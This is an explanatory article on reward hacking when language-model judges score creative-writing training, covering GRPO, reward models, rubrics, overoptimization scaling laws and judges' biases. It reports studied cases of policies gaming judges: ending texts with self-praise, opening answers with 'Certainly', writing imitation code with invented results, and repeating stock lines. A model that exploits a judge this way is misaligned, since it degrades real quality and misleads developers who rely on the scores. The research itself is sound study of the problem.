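# Reward hacking of language-model judges in creative writing training

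## How a writing model is trained against a judge

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training score without getting better at the task behind the score. It occurs wherever developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. In creative writing, the model being trained, called the policy, writes many drafts of a story or poem. A second model, called the judge, scores the drafts, and developers adjust the policy so that drafts like the high scorers become more likely. If the judge overrates something, such as length or a flattering last paragraph, the policy can learn to supply it.

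### Why a story needs a judge

A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics or programming problem. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts such problems at one end of a spectrum and creative writing at the other, because a story has no reference answer and its quality depends on what readers prefer. Two writers can also answer the same prompt with quite different stories and both succeed (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025, *LitBench*).

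Developers use a model to score the stories because training produces too many for human readers to score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model for 200 steps with 512 stories at each step, or 102,400 stories in one fairly short run.

### One training step

Baldo and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released general-purpose model, and drew 32 story prompts per step. The model wrote 16 stories, called rollouts, for each prompt. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The judge gave each rollout a numerical reward, written r_i.

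The training depends on how each rollout did against the others for the same prompt. Its advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G, the size of the group, is 16. The update makes texts with a positive advantage more probable and texts with a negative advantage less probable, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The common form, which Jia and colleagues set out, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Baldo's team omits this step. The common form also limits how far a single update can move the policy and adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

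Training uses only the differences between scores within a group, so a judge that added ten points to every story would not change the result. If all 16 stories for a prompt get the same score, that prompt provides no training signal.

The advantage also applies to the whole text. If a story scores well for its dialogue, the update makes the dialogue more likely, along with the heroine's name, the weather in the second paragraph and the closing line. Only repeated updates can separate what earned the score from what was incidental. Over many groups, the changes to incidental features should average out, and the features that keep earning reward should remain.

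### The kinds of judge

A reward model reads one text and returns one number. It learns from pairs in which somebody preferred one text to the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the preferences to the numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If texts A and B have equal scores, readers are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, readers should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the scores of preferred texts above those of rejected ones. Fein and colleagues built their best reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, an open-weight language model, by adding a layer that converts its internal state into a score. On story pairs held back from training,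 it gave the readers' favourite the higher score 78% of the time. Baldo's team later trained their story-writing model against this judge.

A generative judge writes out its verdict, often after a critique. Jia and colleagues trained one that reads two pieces, sets out principles for judging that kind of writing, critiques both pieces, and then scores each from 0 to 10. Each rollout therefore needs another piece to compare it with, which they take from the same group. The judge in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) gives only a 0 or 1. Some developers train generative judges on preference pairs, and others prompt an off-the-shelf model.

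*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) argues for a generative judge that explains its verdicts, because a plain score or preference doesn't explain why one story is better. In tests by Fein and colleagues, however, explanations did not improve accuracy. Their generative judge that answered only "A" or "B" roughly matched the reward model, while the one that reasoned first dropped to 72%. The best off-the-shelf model they tried in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models reached 56 to 60%, little better than chance.

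A judge can also work through a rubric, a written list of criteria with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have the judge answer yes or no to each criterion and then compute:

R = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / (sum of all weights)

When a rubric gives an unwanted feature a negative weight, a response earns that many points by avoiding the feature, and its score is the share of all possible points it earns. This method was used on medical and scientific questions, but the same arithmetic works for fiction. Suppose a rubric gives 3 for an ending that follows from the plot, 2 for characters who speak differently from one another, and −1 for a narrator who explains the moral. A story with a sound ending, interchangeable dialogue and a stated moral earns 3/6, or 0.5. Cutting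 the moral raises the score to 4/6. Anyone can inspect a rubric, which is an advantage over a reward model's unexplained score, but Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

### Where the preferences come from

A developer can pay annotators to read pairs of texts and choose, collect votes that readers have already cast, or ask another model.

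Fein and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs of stories ranked by upvotes. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in answer to prompts and other users upvote them. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with nearly equal counts. They also kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, since an older story has had longer to gather votes. The longer story won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners balanced, which left 43,827 pairs for training. A reward model trained without this balancing strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

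Even after balancing for length, the votes still reflect the tastes of the forum's voters, and a judge trained on them learns those tastes. When the same researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or some wordplay.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces, mostly in theory, how a consistent shift in annotators' judgments can enter the reward model and then change what the policy writes. When a model replaces the annotators, the policy optimizes toward that model's approximation of human values and inherits its blind spots, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Jia's team saw a small example of this when they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sample critiques for their judge to learn from. Claude gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the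 time, so the team kept only the pairs on which its verdict matched the known preference in both orders.

### A worked example

Suppose the model writes four stories for one prompt, with true quality 6, 6, 5 and 7. The judge scores quality accurately, except that it adds 1.5 to any story that ends by praising itself, as the third one does.

| Story | True quality | Advantage on true quality | Judge's score | Advantage on judge's score |
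|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.375 |
| 3 (praises itself) | 5 | −1 | 6.5 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 7 | +0.625 |

The judge's mean score for the four stories is 6.375. The worst story scores above the mean, so training makes it more likely, while two better stories score below the mean and become less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of each push but not its sign. The best story still gets the largest push, so the policy may be improving in some respects while it learns the habit.

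Suppose the same four stories come up later in training, and all of them except the best now praise themselves. The scores are 7.5, 7.5, 6.5 and 7, with a mean of 7.125, so the best story has an advantage of −0.125. Once all four praise themselves, the bonus cancels out of the advantage and the stories are again ranked by quality. But nothing in the group then discourages self-praise, and any story that omits it starts 1.5 points behind.

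In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created nearly this situation, using instruction-following and health questions instead of fiction. They model the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected self-praise. In the instruction-following run, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, began praising itself often around step 478. It finished at 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for the same training without the bonus. A bonus for particular words took effect much sooner, around step 116. Wang and colleagues link the difference to how often each habit appeared in good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, while self-praise was more common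 in bad ones, so the part of the score that reflected true quality worked against it.

### The working test for reward hacking

Researchers can't measure true quality directly in a real training run, so they track the training score alongside an independent score. The independent score plays no part in the reward and can come from human readers or a different judge. The sign of reward hacking is that the training score rises while the independent score falls. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories, the judge's score kept climbing over the 200 steps. Their independent score came from the creative-writing test of EQ-Bench, a benchmark graded by a language model. It peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

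It also counts as reward hacking when quality stops improving but the training reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this with a weak judge on medical and scientific questions. The training reward rose sharply, while the score from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and then levelled off.

The test is reliable only if the independent score is, because both scores can rise while the writing gets worse. One policy that Jia and colleagues trained against a reward model ended up producing largely unreadable text, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark of writing tasks, the highest of any model in their comparison. On a separate scorer that they had trained on human preferences, it scored 2.83, below every other model except the untrained base.

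### Random and systematic error

Every judge makes mistakes, but training can still work despite many of them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors don't depend on a text's content once its true quality is fixed, while systematic errors depend on some property of the text, such as a keyword or a format.

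If the judge in the example randomly raised or lowered each story's score by 1.5, the changes would help the self-praising story as often as they hurt it. Over thousands of groups they would roughly cancel, and training would still reward quality. A consistent bonus for self-praise always pushes training in the same direction. Each push also makes self-praise more common, so later groups contain more of it to reinforce.

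Egashira and colleagues tested how checker errors affect training, using sums with decimal numbers so that they knew the right answers and could corrupt the checker deliberately. Moderate random error slowed learning but left the final accuracy about the same. Then they had the checker pass any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy began its answers with the word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off below the accuracy it reached with an uncorrupted checker. When the checker instead passed any answer containing "python", the policy wrote imitation code with an invented result at the bottom, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the uncorrupted checker.

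Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, also conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find an error and exploit it repeatedly. They recognize that random errors can do harm too. In one study, a Qwen model lost only a few points when the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The evidence is narrow, since most of it concerns mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors make no difference to training and some help it.

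The mechanism should matter at least as much for fiction. A policy can exploit a judge's error only if the feature behind it appears in some rollout, and a language model asked for a story already produces length, ornament and a tidy closing remark. The judge's accuracy gives little warning, because it counts errors the policy can exploit together with errors it can't. The reward model that Fein and colleagues trained disagrees with readers on 22% of pairs. The policy can gain little from these errors if they are close calls between two decent stories. But if many of them share a feature that the policy can write at will, the run by Baldo and colleagues suggests that 200 steps are enough to find it.

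## How the judge's score and the writing's quality come apart

A policy's writing typically improves before it gets worse, as it did in the story-writing run by Baldo and colleagues. Training past the peak is called overoptimization. Early in training, the rollouts still resemble the texts the judge was trained on, where the features it rewards tend to accompany good writing. As training continues, the policy runs out of easy improvements and drifts towards texts unlike any in the judge's training data.

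### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall on general instructions to a language model. Collecting human verdicts at every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a reference judge in place of human readers, and treated its score as true quality. The reference judge labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the reference judge.

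They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the starting model writes n responses and the judge picks the one it scores highest, so nothing about the model changes. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over texts y from the optimized policy

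Here π(y) is the probability of a text under the optimized policy, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and the logarithms are natural. If the policy gives every text it writes ten times the probability that the starting model gave it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The formulas use the square root of the divergence, d = √KL. With R(d) as the gain in true quality over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were:

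Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the initial improvement, and β determines how much the judge's flaws reduce quality. Both vary by method and judge.

Quality peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βe^(α/β − 1).

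Best-of-n is easier to picture because its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n. This example uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts per prompt (n) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 16 drafts gives 90% of the available gain in quality. Choosing from 22,000 gives a worse text than choosing from 147, although the judge scores it higher. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain in quality peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and falls to zero at d = 7.39. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same effect. The reinforcement learning formula also fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

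Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger judges have a smaller β. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.48 and raises the gain there to 1.79. Penalizing drift from the starting model did not raise the peak in their runs. It worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

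Random error alone would not make quality fall. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to texts outside the range the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge learns to reward length, and the policy can then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

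### How much more data helps

Gao's team found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and that the KL divergence a developer should allow grows as log M. They tested the prediction about the gain with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and smaller judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality, although plain log M did nearly as well. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

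More data therefore increases the gain only slightly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, ten times the 43,827 story pairs that Fein and colleagues used would raise it by only about 10%. However, Aouad and colleagues used no human readers, and they selected or reweighted existing responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

### The same experiment with stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the reference-judge design to fiction in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reference judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 of the Reddit story pairs that Fein and colleagues collected. It picks the better of two stories without giving reasons, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

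The team then used the reference judge to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and trained ten smaller generative judges on those labels. There were two judges at each of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One output only "A" or "B", and the other generated reasoning before its answer.

Policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned from these judges through online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the update makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair is discarded. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already reported that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type training when GPT-4's verdicts are used to measure quality.

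Most runs lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the team saved a batch of stories and gave it an Elo rating based on the reference judge's comparisons. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

The two judges' scores diverged most clearly when a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The judges' ratings are on different scales, so only the directions of change are comparable.

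To compare judges and policies of different sizes, the team entered 16 runs in one tournament rated by the reference judge. They averaged each run's five best ratings and fitted the averages as a linear function of the logarithms of policy size and judge size, with separate slopes for the two kinds of judge.

| Kind of judge | Elo per doubling of policy size | Elo per doubling of judge size |
|---|---|---|
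| Answers only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasons first | 119 | 116 |

The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients for 16 runs, and the team calls it descriptive. It implies a gain of about 245 points from replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one, but the measured gain was 163. The broader finding that a bigger answer-only judge kept helping, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, is easier to trust. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

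Bigger policies also reached higher peaks, but against a reasoning judge the biggest one started declining first. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Gao's team found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results may be compatible, since a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, but Raychev's records of KL divergence are too incomplete to check this.

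Keeping the policy close to its starting point did not help in these runs. DPO's β, which is unrelated to Gao's β, controls how strongly training keeps the policy there. When Raychev and colleagues reduced it from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating from the reference judge rose from 357 to 1,122. This makes sense if the runs ended before overoptimization set in, because until then restricting the policy only limits its improvement.

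### Judges that reason first

On the held-out story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, but training against them usually produced worse policies. Policies trained against answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of the eight settings where the team could compare the two kinds at the same policy size and judge size. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. They also lost less after their peak, falling 60 points on average by the final step, compared with 130 for policies trained against reasoning judges.

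This is weak evidence against reasoning in judges. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so the training method could explain the difference. The reference judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share quirks with the judges that came out ahead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a reference judge that reasons and got the opposite ranking.

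Raychev's team also had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run. It chose the story from the answer-only run in 42 pairs, close to an even split. They call this check inconclusive and present their ranking as conditional on the reference judge.

In every rating in the study, "quality" means the preference of a model trained on Reddit votes, and the 79% agreement applies to stories written by people. Nobody measured whether readers agree with the reference judge about the stories the trained policies wrote. There is reason to doubt that they would, because in one setting 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's peak began with the same line. A reader would notice the repetition within a few stories, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect it, because the line doesn't affect the verdict when both stories have it.

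### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of text pairs, but in *Writing-Zero* the more accurate judge produced the worse policy. On about 1,000 pairs of mostly Chinese creative and workplace writing, Jia and colleagues' reward model picked the preferred text 64.7% of the time and their generative judge 57.5%. The reward model was also more accurate on everyday messages and on two general benchmarks. Yet the policy trained against the reward model ended up producing unreadable text and scored 2.83 on the team's own scorer, while the policy trained against the generative judge scored 3.84.

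The comparison is confounded. The reward model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and the generative judge on roughly 10,000, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. The training algorithms also differed. With the generative judge, a rollout received a reward of +1 for winning its comparison and −1 otherwise, which may have limited the reward from any single exploit.

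The gap was also much smaller when both policies started from a model that had already learned from examples of good writing. The policy trained against the reward model then scored 3.69, and the one trained against the generative judge scored 3.93. Human raters compared those two policies on 166 prompts. They called 120 even, preferred the policy trained against the generative judge on 28, and preferred the other on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

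Even so, the less accurate judge trained the better writer here, as it usually did for Raychev's team. One result favors judges that write out their reasoning and the other favors judges that don't, so a general rule about reasoning cannot explain both. Raychev's team also compared versions of a single judge. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than the later version with 82.3%.

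One reason the judge's score and the writing's quality diverge is that systematic errors do more damage than random ones, but a judge's accuracy counts both equally. A judge that wrongly prefers a twist ending in 20 of 100 pairs can train a worse writer than one that makes 25 errors with no pattern. Raychev and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this in DPO. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one. A wrong verdict changes the gradient for that pair by β∇Δ, whose size and direction depend on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train a policy in different directions. The team offers this as a possible explanation but did not measure it in their runs.

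The test pairs also stay the same while the policy changes. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes how strong optimization leads a policy to write kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A test set of human stories contains few such texts, so a judge can score well on it and still fail on what the policy writes at step 400. Even a change of subject can make a judge fail. Two public reward models that Jia's team tested scored 94 to 95% on RewardBench, a general benchmark, but only 56 to 57% on the creative pairs.

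*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, with their accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Benchmark accuracy was much worse at predicting which reward model would train the better policy, and it correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy. For fiction, the closest equivalent would be testing a judge on pairs of stories from the current policy. This would require collecting new human preferences during training, because the stories at step 50 may look little like those at step 400.

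## What language-model judges prefer in prose

A judge has preferences before any policy trains against it, and these determine what the policy can exploit. The most direct way to find them is to change a text and see how the score changes. Comparing the judge's verdicts with readers' choices over thousands of pairs gives a better estimate of how often the judge is wrong, but is less useful for finding out why.

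### Literary-sounding nonsense

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, altered texts in this way to test OpenAI's GPT models. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, he started from three flat sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with words from set categories, including references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. In one of the most extreme versions, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and photons whispered prayers. The models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10, and he repeated the tests many times.

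Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Length can't explain much of the result, because the extreme version that AFP quotes has 17 words and the original has 14.

AFP gives no scores or number of trials, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed, so the report supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The test is also easy to fail because the starting text is three flat sentences, which most readers would rate low for literary quality. A judge can rank nonsense above them without ranking it above good prose. A stronger test would compare the nonsense with a plain passage that skilled readers admire.

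Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who took no part in the research, told AFP that the effect may not be so different in people, since nearly all forms of reasoning have blind spots. Having human readers rate the same texts would settle the question. But a policy can exploit the weakness in training whether or not people share it. Shevlin also warned that the effect leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of journals that use language models to review submissions.

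The effect also appeared outside fiction. When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, GPT could evaluate it more favorably or less favorably.

Repeating these tests has become harder. After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model could also have encountered his published account in its training data or through a web search. Later tests need new phrases, because a model that recognises the old ones may score them differently even if its preferences have not changed.

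### From the judge's taste to GPT-5's style

Heilig also claims that GPT-5's own odd metaphors come from training against model judges, though he infers this from outside OpenAI. The claim fits the ratings, since a judge with this preference would reward such metaphors during training, and the mechanism is well established in experiments with simpler exploits. Heilig found the same preference in successive GPT models. He argues that such effects can pass from one version to the next when companies use models to judge each other's work.

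But the same evidence fits a simpler explanation. GPT-5 is both the writer and the judge here, so whatever led it to favor such phrases as a judge could also lead it to write them. The cause might be the text it was trained on or the preferences of human annotators, with no model judge involved. Successive versions may resemble one another because they are trained on much the same data.

A controlled experiment could test whether a judge that overrates such phrases is enough to make a model overuse them. Researchers would train two copies of one open model on the same prompts, one with that judge and the other with a judge corrected for the bias, and then count the metaphors each copy writes. If only the first copy developed the habit, the judge would be a sufficient cause. To show that this happened to GPT-5, OpenAI would have to disclose which judges scored its creative writing, and outside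 researchers would need to compare versions of the model from before and after that stage of training.

### Vocabulary, structure and voice

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) found that vocabulary affected judges' scores much less than structure or the author's voice, although Heilig's result might suggest that fancy words matter most. It damaged texts in different ways and measured the loss in score. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, while damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 and removing the author's voice by 2.3. The loss from simpler vocabulary also varied by 0.46 points between repetitions, more than its average. The wider study used two reasoning models and texts ranging from canonical literature to informal online writing.

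The two findings can both be right. Moëll removed ornate words from passages that still had a structure and a voice for the judge to assess. Heilig added ornate words to a text with almost nothing else in it, where vocabulary may have been the only evidence of literary ambition. The experiments also used different texts and models, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

Even a small preference can affect training. If 16 drafts for one prompt have similar plots and a similar voice, a few tenths of a point for vocabulary can decide which drafts score above the mean. Vocabulary is also far easier to change than structure, which a policy has to sustain over a whole story.

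A judge's explanations are not a reliable guide to its preferences either. Moëll compared what the models wrote while rating texts with how their scores changed when the texts were damaged, and found that the two did not always match. A developer therefore cannot tell what affects the score just by reading a judge's critiques, even if their remarks about imagery and character are sensible.

### Agreement with readers' votes

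LitBench, the story pairs Fein and colleagues collected from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, tests a judge's taste on a much larger scale. Its test set contains 2,480 pairs drawn from 3,543 stories, which average 550 words. The test stories date from 2023 or later and the training stories are older, so no story appears in both sets. The winner of each pair led by at least 25% in upvotes. The team balanced both the training and test pairs for length, using 100 bands of length difference.

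Ten off-the-shelf models then judged each test pair in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 73%, and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 all scored between 70 and 71%. With 2,480 pairs, the sampling error on each figure is about one percentage point, so the ranking among those four means little. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and later judges may do better.

A judge can disagree with the vote without being wrong, because upvotes also reflect humour, the time of posting, the author's reputation and the forum's social dynamics, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. However, their trained reward model matched 78% of the votes from the text alone. Claude disagreed with 27% of the votes, so at least five percentage points of that disagreement must come from something in the stories that Claude missed or weighed differently.

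Even the 73% may overstate how well Claude's own taste matches Reddit users' votes. For each family of models, the researchers tested several prompts on 500 training pairs and kept the one that did best. Some prompts asked about qualities such as imagery, tension and originality, but three asked the model to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. A model given one of those three can score well by knowing what Reddit users upvote, even if it would choose differently when asked which story is better.

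To see which qualities win votes, the team broke the differences between paired stories into 32 features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input by a few active features. They described the features in words and fitted a simple model to predict the winner from them. A positive weight means the feature made a story more likely to win.

| Feature of the story | Weight |
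|---|---|
| The protagonist's detailed inner thoughts | +0.178 |
| Storytelling that refers to itself | +0.157 |
| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.139 |
| Warm family relationships | +0.107 |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 |
| Abrupt turn from despair to hope | −0.073 |
| Long passages of world-building | −0.084 |
| Sustained first-person narration | −0.288 |

The simple model picked the winner in 61.2% of held-out pairs, so these features capture only part of what the reward model learned. Each weight describes the effect of one feature when the others stay the same. For example, inner thoughts helped a story and first-person narration hurt it, although the two often occur together.

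Still, a policy trained on these votes might plausibly learn to produce the features on this list, since a narrator's self-examination or a wisecrack is easy to add to almost any story. Fein and colleagues read the features as evidence that the votes contain real signals of quality, and they may be right about stories written by people. But a policy can add the same features whether or not they improve the story.

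### Model-written and expert-edited prose

Nearly all of this evidence concerns stories written by humans, but in training the judge reads stories written by a model. Fein and colleagues checked such stories only once, and the result was much weaker. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. Forty-six paid readers in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 readers for each pair. The readers chose the story that the reward model had rated best 56.4% of the time.

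A 56.4% preference is a small margin between the extremes of 64 stories. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a difference in quality of about 0.26 points, while the 78% that the reward model reached on human stories corresponds to about 1.27. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts individual readers' choices and the second counts pairs that many voters had already decided. The 64 stories may also have been much alike. Even so, a judge that reliably picks the more popular of two human stories can be a weak guide to which model-written story people will like. An earlier version of the paper by Fein and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the model-written pairs.

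A judge's agreement with people can also depend on what it is asked to rate. *CLIN* (2026) compared seven models' scores with human ratings of short literary texts in Persian, some written by people and some by models. Three of its six criteria come from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. On these more structured criteria, agreement depended relatively little on whether a person or a model had written the text. Authorship mattered more for ratings of overall creativity and emotion, which are the qualities a developer would most want to reward in fiction. The models were less reliable overall when they compared a text with a reference than when they scored it alone. Pairwise judging may therefore not always be safer, though this result comes from very short texts in one language.

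Fein and colleagues found a larger gap when they tried their best reward model on public tests of writing quality, which consist largely of edited model-written drafts, many labeled by experts. It picked the preferred version in 50.2% of 1,122 pairs on one test and 47.8% of 1,210 on another, no better than chance. On a smaller test of 301 pairs, it reached 66.8%. A policy trained against this judge would get almost no reward, on average, for the changes preferred in the two larger tests, even if those changes improved the writing.

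The reward model may have failed because it learned from whole stories on a forum, while an editor's change may affect only a sentence or two, or because the forum's readers want different things from experts. The result doesn't establish that judges prefer fluent model prose to expert writing. Testing that would require professional writers and models to answer the same prompts, expert readers to compare the results blind, and the judges to score the same pairs. If the judges then picked the model's text more often than the experts did, training would pull the policy away from expert writing even where the policy could produce it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses expert judgment from the outset by training with rubrics aligned with human experts, although it concerns how research assistants communicate, not fiction.

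### How a judge may acquire its tastes

The best-tested origin of these preferences is an imbalance in the training pairs. When Fein and colleagues left out the length correction, their reward model learned to prefer longer stories. It was trained on 1.03 million pairs, over 20 times as many as in the final set, yet its accuracy on the corrected test levelled off at 70%. More pairs could not remove the preference because the pairs themselves taught it. A trained reward model can learn to prefer length this way, but an off-the-shelf judge may have developed the same preference in some other way.

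Voting may also favor stories with quick appeal. A reader scrolling through a forum can vote for a good punchline within a minute, but may abandon a slow story before reaching its strengths. The twists and wordplay that Fein and colleagues noticed among the winners fit this explanation, as do the positive weight on witty dialogue and the negative weight on world-building. The positive weights on introspection and family warmth fit it less well. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking people to read both stories to the end before choosing, training a second reward model on those choices, and comparing its preferences with those of the first.

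Who voted also matters, and Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged. They did not train a judge on another group's votes, so it remains unclear how much this group shaped the reward model's preferences.

Paid annotators who must choose between many long stories in an hour have reason to rely on signs they can see at a glance, such as length, polish or an impressive vocabulary. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward these signs instead of quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* discusses such biases mostly in theory. An experiment could give the same stories to hurried and unhurried annotators, train one judge on each set of choices, and test whether the judge trained on the hurried choices gives more weight to surface features.

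Another hypothesis is that judges prefer familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to any passage, and it might give higher marks to more probable ones. Heilig's nonsense seems to count against this simplest version, because phrases such as a haemorrhaging corpus in a cryptographic hash are very improbable. Judges might instead prefer a familiar style. A judge trained on admired writing that contains abstract nouns, wounded bodies and whispering objects could treat them as signs of literary quality even in a meaningless sentence. Heilig's ratings alone don't support either version, because he varied the words without separating their literary associations from their probability.

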